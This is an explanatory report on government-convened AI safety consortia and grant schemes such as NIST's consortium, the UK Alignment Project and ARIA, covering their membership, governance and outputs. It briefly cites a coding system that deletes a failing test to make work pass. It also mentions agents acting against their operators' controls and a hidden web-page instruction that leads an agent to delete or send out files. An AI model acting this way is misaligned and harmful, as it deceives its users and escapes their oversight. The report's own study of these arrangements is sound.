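# Government-convened research consortia and grant partnerships on AI safety

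## What these arrangements are and why governments set them up

In a government-convened research arrangement, a public body brings outside organisations together to do or fund research under terms it sets. These organisations can be companies, universities, charities or agencies of other states. Most such arrangements on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, date from after 2023. The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on the safety of learning machines earlier, in 2017. The best-studied precedent for these arrangements is SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers that dates from 1987.

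Much of the research concerns alignment, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) defines as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. A coding system that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is a small example of misalignment. Most of the remaining work measures what a system can do, how often it fails and how reliable the tests used to measure this are.

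Several of these arrangements operate through an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises government. The British one, the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to this work. Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Neither body licenses AI models, and both need developers to give them access voluntarily, which helps to explain why they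 put so much effort into partnerships.

### Four kinds of arrangement

The most important differences between these arrangements are who pays, who chooses the work and who owns the results. These differences divide them into membership consortia, pooled funds, national research programmes and contracted programmes.

A membership consortium is a standing group whose members sign common terms and contribute staff, data or fees to a shared research plan. The main example in AI safety is the US consortium, which NIST founded in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and has since renamed. NIST received over 600 letters of interest and opened with more than 200 member organisations. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside party share work. Most CRADAs have two parties, such as the one NIST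 lists between the US centre and the non-profit OpenMined, but the consortium uses a common text for its members. The laboratory can contribute people, equipment and facilities, and can accept money, but it may not pay the other party, so consortium members bear their own costs. NIST shapes the agenda by drawing up the task groups they work in. Under the CRADA statute, an outside party ordinarily keeps title to what its own employees invent, and the government receives a licence to use the invention. Anyone may use the guidelines that NIST publishes.

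A pooled fund is one grant competition with several funders, who use a single selection process rather than each picking their own projects. The main example is the UK Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute runs with support from other public agencies, AI companies and philanthropic funders. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The funders share this selection process, but their money is not all managed together. Business Today (2026) reported that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution. The results of a research grant ordinarily belong to the recipient's university or institute, subject to the grant's conditions.

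A grant supports research that serves a public purpose, and the recipient largely decides how to do it. A contract buys something the agency wants for itself, so the agency specifies the result and can withhold payment if it falls short. In practice the two overlap. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, a separate scheme for academics and non-profits, normally pays grants monthly in arrears against reports on milestones, much as a buyer would pay a supplier.

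In a national research programme, a government gives a budget to a public body or research organisation to spend on a national agenda. Ministers set the budget and broad themes, and the organisation selects researchers, whose universities usually keep the results. In Canada, for example, the research organisation CIFAR runs part of the programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (below, the Canadian institute). Large single awards only partly fit this category. NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on testing AI, a payment that a CRADA would not have allowed. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes a grant of C$300 million to the non-profit that Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, launched in 2025. A grant from two states to one recipient fits none of the four kinds well, but it is included here because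 it is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

In a contracted programme, an agency sets technical goals, pays selected teams to meet them, and usually has others test the work. DARPA's GARD programme funded defences against inputs crafted to fool a model, and its Assured Autonomy programme funded work on evidence that self-directing machines are safe. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with specialists in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. US contractors usually own their inventions and the government gets a licence, but an agency can negotiate wider rights, including the open release of software.

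Some organizations take part in more than one kind of arrangement. ARIA, CIFAR and the Canadian institute all back the Alignment Project. Microsoft and OpenAI also fund it, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) lists both companies as members of the US consortium.

### The main arrangements side by side

| Arrangement and kind | Start | Convenor | Participants | Public money | Private money | Main deliverable |
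|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consortium (membership consortium) | February 2024 | NIST | Over 200 at launch, later over 280 | No payments to members under a CRADA | Members' expertise, products, data or models | Guidelines and methods for measuring AI |
| Alignment Project (pooled fund) | July 2025 | UK institute | 16 named backers; over 60 funded projects | Part of a total of over £27m | £5.6m from OpenAI; up to £5m in Amazon computing credits; other sums | Alignment research |
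| Canadian institute's research (national programme) | November 2024 | Government of Canada | Researchers funded through CIFAR, and federal scientists | C$50m over five years for the institute | None in that budget | Safety research |
| LawZero grant (borderline) | 2026 | Canada and Germany | One non-profit | C$300m | None in that sum | "Scientist AI", a system to monitor other AI agents |
| Assured Autonomy (contracted programme) | 2017 | DARPA | Teams that DARPA selected | DARPA awards | No pooled contribution | Tools and evidence for judging safety |
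| GARD (contracted programme) | 2019 | DARPA | Teams that DARPA selected | DARPA awards | No pooled contribution | Defences and a shared test platform |
| Safeguarded AI (contracted programme) | 2024 | ARIA | Teams that ARIA selected | £59m at launch | No pooled contribution | Mathematical methods for assuring safety |
| SEMATECH (membership consortium, precedent) | 1987 | US chip makers with the Defense Department | 14 founding firms | About $100m a year at first | Roughly matching dues from members | Shared manufacturing research |

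The Alignment Project's total combines public and private funding. When the UK government announced the total in February 2026, it gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution. The deliverable listed for the US consortium is something it aims to produce. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not made public any record of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

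### Changes of name

Both institutes have changed their names since they opened, and the American one has done so twice:

- **November 2023:** the UK government opens the AI Safety Institute (AISI).
- **By February 2024:** NIST has established the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI).
- **February 2025:** the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute and keeps the abbreviation AISI.
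- **June 2025:** the US centre becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **By 12 October 2026:** the US centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The latest American name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and defines the new term as covering the same technologies. The word in the centre's title therefore refers to AI in general, though researchers usually use it for machines that surpass human ability. The order does not change existing contracts and grants. The US consortium has changed its name along with the centre.

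CAISI can stand for either the US centre or the Canadian institute. In the list of backers on the fund's own website, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it means the Canadian institute, but a reader who knows it as the US centre could easily conclude that the US government helps to pay for the fund. In NIST's documents from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026, it means the US centre, and older items on the centre's website still use it. ARIA can cause similar but lesser confusion, because NIST also uses that abbreviation for a programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.

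### The reasons governments offer

The economic argument starts from spillover, the part of one party's research benefit that reaches others without payment. Suppose a method for catching deceptive answers costs £10 million to develop and would be worth £4 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain £20 million, yet no company will spend £10 million on a benefit of £4 million. If they split the bill, each pays £2 million and comes out ahead. The trouble is that four of them would still profit if they paid £2.5 million each and the fifth paid nothing, so every company has a reason to wait for the others. A government can end the wait by putting in money itself, or by making a contribution the price of entry. (It does not follow that cooperation always increases research; in the formal models it sometimes lowers the total.)

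This reasoning works best for pre-competitive research, whose results rival firms can share because none expects to sell them directly. A clear example is a standard template for documenting a dataset, one of the planned outputs in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The reasoning applies less clearly to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (July 2025). But a model that does what its user wants is also a better product, and officials in the same announcement described trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, so developers have commercial reasons to do some alignment research unaided.

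The case for public money is stronger for work to which those reasons don't apply, namely theory that is far from any product and attempts by outsiders to show that a developer's methods fail. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, came close to making the second point when her company joined the fund, saying that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. The 800 applications show that many researchers wanted the money, but they are weaker evidence that companies spend too little, since a grant of up to £1 million would attract applicants in most fields.

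Governments also convene consortia because they lack expertise. The most capable models, and the people who build them, are mostly inside a few companies. The UK institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, but the US centre has far fewer resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, and reports that its director was out within days of being hired in April. A consortium lets an agency in that position draw on expertise it cannot afford to employ. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls during training or testing, and members of a consortium task group on agents gave feedback on them. The weakness of this arrangement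 is that some of the best-informed advisers work for the companies whose systems the advice concerns.

Governments also convene these groups to develop standards, which need broad agreement to have any effect. NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary, and a company is more likely to follow a text that it helped to write. One of the consortium's task groups prepares "zero drafts", NIST's term for early versions of standards that are submitted to the private-sector process that produces the final ones. Objections are easier to settle during drafting than after a standard is finished, which is a reason to admit users, academics and civil society groups as well as developers. With more than 280 members, however, there is a risk that the consortium can agree only on standards that require little.

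Governments also seek national advantage from these arrangements. UK ministers presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to speed up adoption and keep Britain's competitive edge, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the LawZero grant strengthens "sovereign AI capacity". NIST goes further and lists US dominance of international standards among the US centre's tasks. That aim is hard to reconcile with broad agreement, at least when other countries have to be included.

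## How the US consortium admits members and governs their work

Every ordinary member of the US consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. The 2023 template, which NIST released for its first applicants to evaluate, is the fullest guide to what members pay, who makes decisions and how results reach the public. In 2026 NIST changed the consortium's research scope and sent existing members an amendment to the agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, explain the amended rules on admission, staffing and publicity but little else, so some of the template's other terms may have changed.

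### Admission step by step

An organisation applies with a letter of interest stating the role it wants, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. The applicant also names a principal investigator, who will be its main contact for research. It should leave out trade secrets, because NIST does not treat anything in a letter as proprietary. Individuals cannot join in a personal capacity, so an academic can take part only through a university or another legal entity. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply.

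NIST defines a useful contribution broadly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the Federal Register notice that announced the group, asked for expertise in 17 areas, from red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to psychometrics and economic analysis. Members were also to bring models, data, infrastructure or workshop space. Some early members described their planned contributions in statements that NIST published in 2024. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up, pointed to its open-source toolkit for evaluating language models, and Civic Hacker promised staff, software, prototypes and memos.

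Once an applicant has sent its letter, NIST screens it under internal procedures. NIST's public guidance gives no criteria for this screening, but says that complete letters are taken in order of arrival. Only about a third of the first 600 applicants were members when the consortium opened. NIST admitted more organisations from that group later, so slow processing explains part of the gap. Other applicants may have sent incomplete letters, failed the screening or declined to sign.

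Organisations that missed the consortium's first application window had to wait more than two years for another. In its 2023 notice, NIST promised to accept letters on an ongoing basis, but it stopped after 75 days, on 15 January 2024. It was still asking latecomers to wait in June 2025, when it updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Applications reopened on 29 May 2026 with no deadline, and NIST (2026) expects to review them about twice a year.

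An applicant that passes the screening receives the CRADA, and someone with the legal power to bind the organisation must sign it. The principal investigator can sign only with that power. NIST may offer a separate agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

The agreement must also name everyone who works on consortium business, including temporary helpers and staff who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or other members. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment naming them. During the 2026 changeover, NIST left these staffing amendments until it had finished the general round, so a specialist hired in July might have waited some time to start consortium work. Because of this rule, NIST knows who may have seen unpublished results, which is important when rival companies share a working group. The rule suits a laboratory with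 a stable team better than a company that wants to send different engineers as questions arise.

### Who joined and who did not

NIST has published several membership figures, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | Over 600 | Letters of interest since 2 November 2023 |
| 8 February 2024 | Over 200 | Members at launch |
| December 2024 | Over 290 | Members at about the time of the first plenary |
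| May 2026 | Over 280 | Organisations that NIST said the consortium had brought together |
| 20 October 2026 | 190 | Entries on NIST's public list of members |

Members first met in person at the plenary at the University of Maryland, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. The member list that NIST updated in October 2026 has about 100 fewer entries than the figure for that winter, and it includes a few universities twice. The amendment is the most likely cause of the drop. When NIST announced the new scope, it said that existing members had to sign the amendment, and an organisation that refused or was slow to sign would presumably drop off the list. Paperwork errors may also have contributed, since members had to ask NIST for a corrected draft if their amendment contained a misspelt name or the wrong principal investigator.

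The first list of members, from NIST (2024), was very mixed. It included the main American developers of advanced models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), chip makers such as NVIDIA and Intel, and non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research. Many of the others were banks, hospitals, universities, law firms, accountants, defence contractors, trade associations and civil rights groups that use AI or advise on it. Members included the tractor maker Deere & Company, the New York Public Library and the state of Kansas's information technology office. Five organisations had provisional status, including Stability AI, which develops image generators, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions.

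The most notable developer missing from the consortium was Elon Musk's company xAI. *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, March 2025) reported that xAI had signed an agreement to work with the US centre, whose staff had been bracing for cuts by Musk's government cost-cutting team. The agreement may not have involved the consortium, because the centre also works with developers individually. By October 2026, the company was on the members' list under its newer name, SpaceXAI.

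Two non-profits that warn about the dangers of AI were also missing at the start. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, noted the absence of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. OODA Loop's *Will the AI Safety Institute and the Consortium Model Insure an AI* mentions that the Center for Humane Technology was missing. The Future of Life Institute has since joined, but the Center for Humane Technology is still not listed. Neither the first list nor the latest includes any of the big Chinese developers. These absences don't show that NIST turned anyone away, since the organisations may never have applied.

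Several well-known members have disappeared from the list since 2024, including the research and advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center and Data & Society, Stanford University, and the AFL-CIO's institute. Bank of America, Pfizer and Visa have also gone, while the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain, so the departures are not limited to critics. The loss is clearest among organisations that build or share open models, with Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI all missing from the latest list.

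### What members pay

Under the template, each member pays NIST $1,000 a year. With 280 members, the fee yields $280,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two specialists and under 3% of the $10 million that the Associated Press gave as the US centre's annual allocation. SEMATECH's members initially paid roughly $100 million a year in dues. The NIST fee may no longer exist. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of that year's notice, describes joining as free, and NIST's July 2026 guidance mentions no charge.

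Whatever has happened to the fee, staff time costs members far more. If a member assigns two researchers to a working group for one day a week each, and each costs $250,000 a year with overheads, their time costs $100,000 a year, a hundred times the fee. A large developer would barely notice, but a charity with five employees would be giving up 8% of its working hours. NIST cannot compensate the charity under a CRADA, so the low fee makes it easy for a small organisation to join but does little to help it take part. Organisations with staff to spare can attend more meetings and write more of the drafts.

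The lack of money also limits what the group can attempt. Members can compare methods they already use, or agree on a standard way to describe a dataset, alongside their other work. An experiment that needs a full-time team for a year, or a lot of computing, requires a member willing to pay for it or a separate grant, such as the one NIST gave Carnegie Mellon.

### Who decides

Under the template, members do the research in working groups, with steering committees above them. NIST's consortium manager has final authority. For example, members of a working group writing a form for documenting AI models might disagree over whether developers should list the sources of their training data. If the developers object, the universities and privacy groups are in favour, and the steering committee fails to find a compromise, the NIST manager can decide either way, whatever most members prefer.

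Because NIST can settle disputes among members, no single company can veto a guideline, and small members can't band together to outvote the companies whose systems it concerns. In 2024, OODA Loop asked whether a consortium of more than 200 organisations, each with its own interests, would be a help or a hindrance in practice. NIST's authority is a reasonable answer to that worry, but it also means the consortium can be only as independent as NIST, which follows the priorities of the government of the day.

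The 2026 changes show how much control this gives NIST. It announced a revised scope and six task groups (its current term for the working groups), then asked existing members to agree. NIST may well have consulted some of them beforehand, but a member that disliked the new direction could do little formally except refuse to sign. One of the six groups serves the government's own needs by working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST also warns applicants that activities can change with government priorities and that it may not use the products they offer.

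Members do have informal power, because NIST relies on voluntary contributions. A developer that dislikes a project can keep its models and engineers out of it. If the leading developers did that, a project on measuring advanced models would suffer badly. Law firms and libraries have less power, since few projects would stop if they lost interest.

### How a result reaches the public

Suppose a university laboratory in one of the working groups makes a discovery about a popular test for deceptive answers: models get very different scores when someone rewords the questions. The template takes this invented result through five steps:

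1. The laboratory shares the result with NIST.
2. An embargo applies, and the laboratory holds back its own publication.
3. The proposed publication goes through a 30-day review.
4. The consortium publishes the result collectively.
5. The laboratory publishes its own paper.

A thirty-day review is a short delay by academic standards, and such reviews ordinarily let the parties remove confidential material. The wait for the collective publication could be much longer, since it may depend on how quickly other members finish their parts. A long wait would be a problem for a doctoral student who needs a paper, and a result about a particular model could become useless if the developer replaces the model in the meantime. Researchers with these concerns have a good reason to do their most urgent work outside the consortium.

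The sequence also has benefits. A company may be more willing to share an unflattering result if it will first appear in a joint document, next to similar results from its rivals, than if one university can announce it. The rule also stops a member from rushing to publish joint work as its own.

Outsiders, however, have to rely on the consortium's finished documents. In the 2023 notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" and would provide a hub for interested parties. The application page, updated in October 2026, keeps the sentence about the hub but omits the promise of openness. NIST offers members the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

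### Inventions and excluded tests

Suppose the laboratory also writes a patentable program that rewords test questions automatically. Under an ordinary CRADA, the laboratory would own the invention. The consortium's template instead puts inventions in the public domain, where anyone can use them without permission or payment. This rule is sensible for a group that develops measurements, because a better test is most useful when everyone can adopt it. It also means that hundreds of members don't have to negotiate licences with one another.

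The same rule gives companies a reason to keep their most valuable techniques out of the working groups. A developer loses little by helping to design a form for describing datasets, but it could lose a good deal by working there on a new method of training models to be honest, if it hopes the method will make its product better than a rival's. The terms therefore favour research on measuring and documenting AI systems over research on making them safer, at least where the safety method has commercial value.

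The template also excludes model tests that raise national security concerns. For example, the laboratory could not test, as consortium work, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The exclusion makes sense because the members include competitors and foreign organisations, and a detailed account of which dangerous requests succeeded would itself be dangerous. The US centre does its national security testing under separate agreements with developers, and joining the consortium does not automatically include an organisation in those agreements.

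That leaves members some room to work on the methods behind such tests. In 2026 NIST restarted a task group on chemical and biological security to share insights on new approaches to measurement and evaluation. PolicyRisk also describes a provision for separate research groups on national security, which eligible members could enter only at NIST's discretion and under additional security requirements. NIST had not settled the requirements for that work when it published the notice in May.

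### What members may say in public

The 2023 template had a rule on public statements, but in practice members could still describe the consortium in their own words. The statements on a page NIST published in 2024 varied widely. Apollo Research wrote about managing risks from the most powerful AI systems, while the founder of Civic Hacker spoke about building "anti-oppressive technologies". Others advertised themselves. Casepoint, for example, introduced itself as a leading company in data discovery before mentioning the consortium.

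The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed text. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI. The text also includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product, and cites two Federal Register notices. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go further. On social media, members may reshare public information that originated with NIST. Anyone planning an op-ed should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who work with NIST's public affairs office to review and clear it.

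NIST has a good reason for part of the 2026 rule. Its reputation depends on neutral measurement, and a company could easily use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its product. But a ban on claims of endorsement would solve that problem, and the rule goes much further. A member that thinks a guideline is too weak can say so within its working group, but it needs NIST's clearance to tell the public how the group arrived at the text. This matters most for organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which do much of their work through public argument. Their membership makes the consortium more representative, but it gives outsiders less of a check on NIST than they might expect.

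It is unclear whether members must clear all their articles with NIST or only those about the consortium. The fixed text governs what members say about the consortium, but the clearance process applies to any "external piece, such as an Op-Ed", with no stated limit on subject. The narrower reading is more plausible, and it would leave members free to criticise AI policy, or NIST itself, as long as they did not mention the consortium. Under the broader reading, a privacy group would have to send NIST every article it wrote about AI, which few such groups would accept.

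## What the US consortium has produced and how its purpose changed

NIST took the US consortium's first tasks from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave NIST a list of AI documents to write, many due by 26 July 2024. In June 2024, NIST's chief AI adviser set out the deadlines in *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) and described the consortium's working groups as a way to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and NIST has since rewritten the consortium's purpose to focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI.

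### The five original working groups

NIST created the five groups after a workshop in November 2023. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote that people from the open-source foundation LF AI & Data had joined all of them to contribute to "planned deliverables".

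Those deliverables are hard to match to published documents, partly because NIST already had another group working on subjects that overlapped with at least three of the consortium's five. NIST had opened this group, the Generative AI Public Working Group, in June 2023, eight months before the consortium, and it worked in a shared online space.

NIST was required to produce a companion on generative AI risk to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It published the companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. In its account of how it wrote the document, NIST credits consultations in the public group, which had concentrated on governance, the provenance of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents. The consortium had little time to contribute to the first version, because NIST released the draft on 29 April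 2024, less than twelve weeks after the consortium opened. Its members may have influenced the revision between April and July.

The synthetic content group had a similar problem. The order called for a report on ways to authenticate content, trace its origin and label machine-made content, for example with a watermark. NIST also planned to cover ways to stop image generators from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of real people. A draft came out on the same day in April. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* again named the public group as the body supporting the assignment.

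In 2023, NIST told prospective members that they would develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. The nearest result is ARIA, the NIST programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts, which began in May 2024. ARIA tests an application at three levels. Testers first check what the model can do, then red teams try to break its safeguards, and finally ordinary users try it under normal conditions. NIST hoped this would connect a model's abilities to the harm or benefit people experience. NIST runs ARIA as its own programme, though, and outside developers submit the applications it tests. NIST (2025) reported on the pilot in November 2025, so the first results came well over a year after the order's deadline for starting such work.

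Red-teaming is the area with the least output. NIST was due to issue guidelines on it by July 2024, but the closest thing it released that month was a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The technology trade association ITI responded to the draft by asking for more technical red-teaming guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*. The request suggests that companies did not think the instructions they had were adequate.

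Two documents cover safety and security. One extends NIST's advice on secure software to building AI models. JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* explains that it adds practices for choosing data and for training, adjusting and evaluating a model, partly to protect the training data from tampering. The other is the misuse draft, which NIST issued in the name of the US centre. MeriTalk described it as 27 pages with seven approaches to reducing the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

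The misuse draft also gives a rare view of how a consortium member tried to influence a text. Schuett wrote *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford non-profit that belonged to the consortium. He sat on one of the safety and security group's task forces, but the centre sent its comments through the public consultation, which was also open to outsiders. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations, also used the consultation and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of January 2025. That is the alliance's own estimate, but readers can compare its comments with the two drafts, which they cannot do for advice that a member gave inside a working group.

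The consortium may have contributed more than the documents suggest, because a NIST scientist who heard a good idea in a working group could have used it without naming the source. The groups may also have been slow to start because NIST was short of money. VentureBeat reported at the launch that senators had asked for $10 million to establish the US centre and that the fate of the request was unclear. Still, the most traceable advice came through an open working group and public comments, neither of which required anyone to sign a CRADA.

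### What members presented in December 2024

By the time of the plenary in Maryland, the consortium had work of its own to discuss. NIST singled out three presentations.

The most practical was about a voluntary reporting template for the Generative AI Profile. The profile suggests actions for managing risk, but two organisations that follow it may record their actions quite differently. A hospital might describe how often its chatbot invented a drug dose, while a bank might list the staff who approved its chatbot. A common template would let them share risk data that others could compare. Members presented findings on how organisations could use one.

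Another presentation was about testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It covered capability assessment (what the model can do), threat modelling (who might misuse it, and how) and evaluation methodology (how to design a sound test). Testers need a realistic picture of the attacker before they can interpret a score, because a model may do well in a biology exam and still give little help to an attacker whose main difficulty is laboratory skill.

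The remaining presentation assessed the safeguards on models that developers offer as a service. Users reach these models through the developer's own systems, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Members discussed the difficulties of protecting the models from deliberate misuse and what to do next.

NIST's account gives the subject of each presentation but not the findings, so an outsider cannot judge the quality of the work from it. It does show that members had done work in at least three areas within ten months, and that some of that work went beyond what the public working group had covered.

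### A shared vocabulary for AI agents

The consortium's clearest public result is NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US centre published in August 2025. It reports on a consortium workshop in January 2025, where about 140 experts discussed how to classify the tools that AI agents use. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act as well as write, for example by searching the web, running code or making a purchase. NIST said nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive classification of these tools. Without one, a developer that says its agent has "web access" might mean that the agent can only read pages, or that it can also fill in forms and spend money.

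The experts did not settle on a single scheme. They proposed seven ways to sort tools:

- what the tool lets the agent do
- what outside resources it can reach
- how much harm it could cause, and whether anyone could reverse it
- how reliably it works
- whether it operates through text, robotics commands or some other medium
- how easily people can monitor its use
- how much discretion the agent has in using it

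NIST worked two of these into full classifications. The first divides tools by purpose. Some let an agent perceive its surroundings (a search engine or an internal database), others help it reason (a calculator or a planning program), and others let it act (a code interpreter, a telephone line or a robotic arm). The second combines what the agent may change with how far its surroundings can be trusted, and NIST gave an example for each combination:

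| Surroundings | Agent can only read | Agent can make limited changes | Agent can make changes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a chosen set of documents | Working in one application through its own interface | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a topic on the open web | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

The table helps explain why the same weakness can be a nuisance in one product and a serious danger in another. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent mistakes it for an order from its user. A research agent that can only read might put a false claim in its report, but an agent that controls a whole computer might delete files or send them to a stranger.

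NIST wrote that the consortium "contributed valuable expertise to shape these taxonomies". The taxonomies help developers describe an agent but give them no way to measure how often it fails. NIST also acknowledged that a classification by risk depends on where and how someone deploys the system, which a list of tools cannot capture.

### Criticism of the public record

The consortium's goals had been public since its launch, when NIST said it expected members to set up a space for sharing knowledge and data, carry out joint research under a common plan, and assess test systems and prototypes. NIST had also published its accounts of the plenary and the agents workshop. FedScoop's complaint that NIST had shared no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments is therefore too strong if taken literally.

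FedScoop is still right about the larger point, because those two accounts are a thin record of more than two years of work by over 280 organisations. They include no minutes, list of finished projects or comparison of results with the original goals. An outsider could not tell from them whether the joint research plan existed, or which of the five groups had stopped meeting.

NIST described the consortium more favourably in May 2026. It said the consortium had brought organisations together to develop "science-based and empirically backed guidelines and standards" and had laid a foundation for global AI metrology, the science of measuring AI. But this repeats NIST's February 2024 statement of the consortium's purpose almost word for word, and the announcement names no guideline, dataset or tool that members had completed. NIST could have answered much of the criticism with a one-page list,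 and an agency with many finished products would ordinarily want to advertise them.

Some of the silence may have an innocent explanation. Companies will not describe the weaknesses of their safeguards in a meeting if the minutes go online, and published work on biological misuse can help attackers. NIST could still publish project titles, end dates and the names of the documents the projects informed.

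### The changes of purpose in 2025 and 2026

The first known change came in March 2025, when Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members an amended agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, as reprinted in EMEA Tribune, says the amendment removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. NIST's original call for members had asked for "responsible AI" by name. The amendment also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its provenance and labelling synthetic material. It instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

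An expert in fairness can still test a model under another heading, so deleting that skill from a list does not by itself end a project. The loss of the content tools was more serious because it removed most of the stated purpose of the synthetic content group. The new priority was also hard to turn into research. A laboratory can measure some kinds of political slant, for example by asking a model to write the same speech for candidates of two parties and comparing the quality. But deciding which answer to a disputed question is neutral requires a political judgement, and "human flourishing" is even vaguer.

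Separate reporting supports Wired's account. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. She said this put a strain on NIST, which has long guarded its reputation for being apolitical.

A quiet period followed. In December 2024 NIST had expected to take new applications during 2025, but it took none that year. The agents article in August was the main public sign of activity, and it described a workshop held before the amendment. In the Federal Register notice of May 2026, NIST called the consortium's research "ongoing". But two months later, in its guidance for members, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that they had at least slowed down. One plausible cause is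 Trump's revocation of the executive order that had given the working groups their tasks.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan, a document of policy recommendations, proposed a new role for the consortium. It would bring industry together to build a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", as quoted by FedScoop. The plan also affected the consortium indirectly because, according to the think tank Brookings, it instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The consortium's first purpose was to help organisations put that framework into practice, and its reporting template was for a companion to the framework. Brookings compared the administration's demands on AI developers to the top-down control that the president said he opposed.

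NIST carried out the plan's recommendation on 29 May 2026, when it announced the consortium's new name, the NIST AI Consortium, and its revised scope. The old name was out of date, since it referred to an institute that had lost the word "safety" from its own title almost a year earlier, as MeriTalk noted. NIST now wanted members to help build a system for evaluating AI, invest in science that uses AI, and promote AI technology developed in the United States. It promised in the announcement to continue "some" of the earlier work, and by July it was promising to continue "much" of it.

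The later name, NIST SI Consortium, only reflects the government-wide change of terminology that autumn.

### The task groups since May 2026

NIST announced six task groups in May and has since added a seventh. They cover most of the subjects that the original five covered. The last column of the table compares the two sets by subject.

| Task group | Its work | Closest subject in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
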